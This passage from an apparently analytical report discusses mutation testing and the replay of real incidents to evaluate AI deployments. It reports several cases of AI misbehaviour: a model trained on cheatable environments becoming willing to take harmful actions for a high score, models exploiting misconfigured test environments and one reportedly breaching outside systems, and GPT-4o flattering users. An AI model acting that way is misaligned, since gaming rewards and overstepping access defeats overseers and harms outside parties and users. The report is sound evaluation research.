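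The replay also supplies the real failure that the realism formula needs. The pharmacy may find that the mutant without the rule about asking for other medicines fails on nearly the same requests as the replay, while the mutant with a ten-pack limit fails on none of them. That would be some evidence about which of its seeded defects resemble a mistake it has really made.

Anthropic has several times done what amounts to a replay. The clearest case is its testing of the length limit, where one real edit passed the first set of tests but was caught by a broader set. Anthropic also ran an automated review of the code containing the idle-session bug, which Claude Opus 4.7 found and Claude Opus 4.6 missed. That result covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which parts of the code the reviewer would need to see. After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that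 better distinguish working from broken versions, which is mutation analysis with real defects.

Anthropic has also replayed defects in training, using 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score, and it behaved worse than the model before this training and several public Claude models. The defects were far more concentrated than in an ordinary training run. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments, it flagged over 10 percent of them for problems of any kind. The mutant is therefore probably much worse than a model trained with accidental defects, and a test that catches it might miss a milder failure.

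Outsiders can seldom reproduce a failure caused by training. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, and reproducing it would require the original reward signals and user ratings. Prompts are easier to obtain when companies publish them. After the failure of May 2025, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps every version of a file. Willison found the lines there that xAI added in July 2025 to stop Grok from basing its opinions on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Removing those lines would give a tester a mutant based on a real fix.

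A published prompt may still be incomplete. The instructions that caused the antisemitic posts came from code, and outsiders know their wording because xAI included it in its statement. xAI's statement on the May 2025 failure described the added instruction only in general terms. Even the company can't replay some failures. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Claude Sonnet 4, though it suspected the model had been affected, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.

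### Which failures become public

Users could see the effects of nine of the ten failures. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a change in its tone soon attracted attention. If a pharmacy assistant gave a wrong dose to three parents a month, the error might go unnoticed. This difference in visibility could also explain why no deleted rule appears in the table. The instruction about South Africa affected answers to unrelated questions, while a missing rule is noticeable only when somebody raises its subject.

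Anthropic found the failure that was invisible to users almost by chance, in a review of its test runs prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's later review found other misconfigured environments that models had made use of without harming any outside system.

The table also can't show how often tests work. A failure that tests catch before release rarely becomes an incident, so a collection of incidents consists mostly of failures that tests missed. The table doesn't show which company makes the most mistakes either. Anthropic accounts for six of the ten rows partly because it publishes detailed post-mortems. News.at's *OpenAI machte weitere KI-Probleme öffentlich* reports that OpenAI has since adopted a procedure for disclosing such problems more openly, so a rise in its published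 failures may reflect better reporting.

All ten failures happened at companies that develop their own models. A deployer such as the pharmacy is more likely to paste in the wrong policy or connect the wrong database, and has little reason to publish an account of the mistake. The mix of failures in the table may therefore not represent the mix in ordinary deployments.

Incident databases do not remove these biases and can add errors. The OECD's incident monitor has at least three entries for Meta's failure. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) correctly attributes the failure to Irregular's configuration, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the model itself as misconfigured. A tester who relied on that description would mutate the wrong part of the system. *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children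 and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) merges the incident with an unrelated court ruling. The monitor labels these summaries as AI-generated. They may help a tester find incidents, but replaying one requires the old and new configurations and the requests that failed.

### A minimum standard or a false assurance

On one view, any suite should be able to detect seeded defects before anyone worries about subtler faults. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery in April 2025, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. If a tester had trained a separate mutant to break each rule in the Model Spec, one would have flattered users, and the launch tests would probably have failed to detect it. The tester could have found this gap in the tests without foreseeing that a new reward signal would cause the problem.

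Seeded defects would have helped less with most of the other failures. A graded series of mutants might have shown that Claude Code's tests were too coarse to detect a small loss of quality. But a perfect mutation score would not have made xAI's employees submit their edits for review, and few testers would think of seeding a fault that begins after an hour of inactivity.

The opposing view is that a high score makes people trust a suite more than they should. OpenAI's experience supports this, since good test results outweighed the doubts of experts who turned out to be right. A high mutation score would have added to those good results, but if the mutants had all come from deleting system prompt instructions, it would have contained almost no information about how a new reward changes a model's behaviour.

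A suite that catches nearly all the seeded defects may still miss many real failures, because many of the real changes in the incidents were of a kind that the usual mutation operators don't produce. A deployer can make the score harder to misread by reporting replayed failures separately, for example as 38 of 40 seeded defects caught and two of five replayed failures caught. Five replays are too few for a reliable rate, but readers who saw that result would be less likely to assume that the suite catches 95 percent of real failures.
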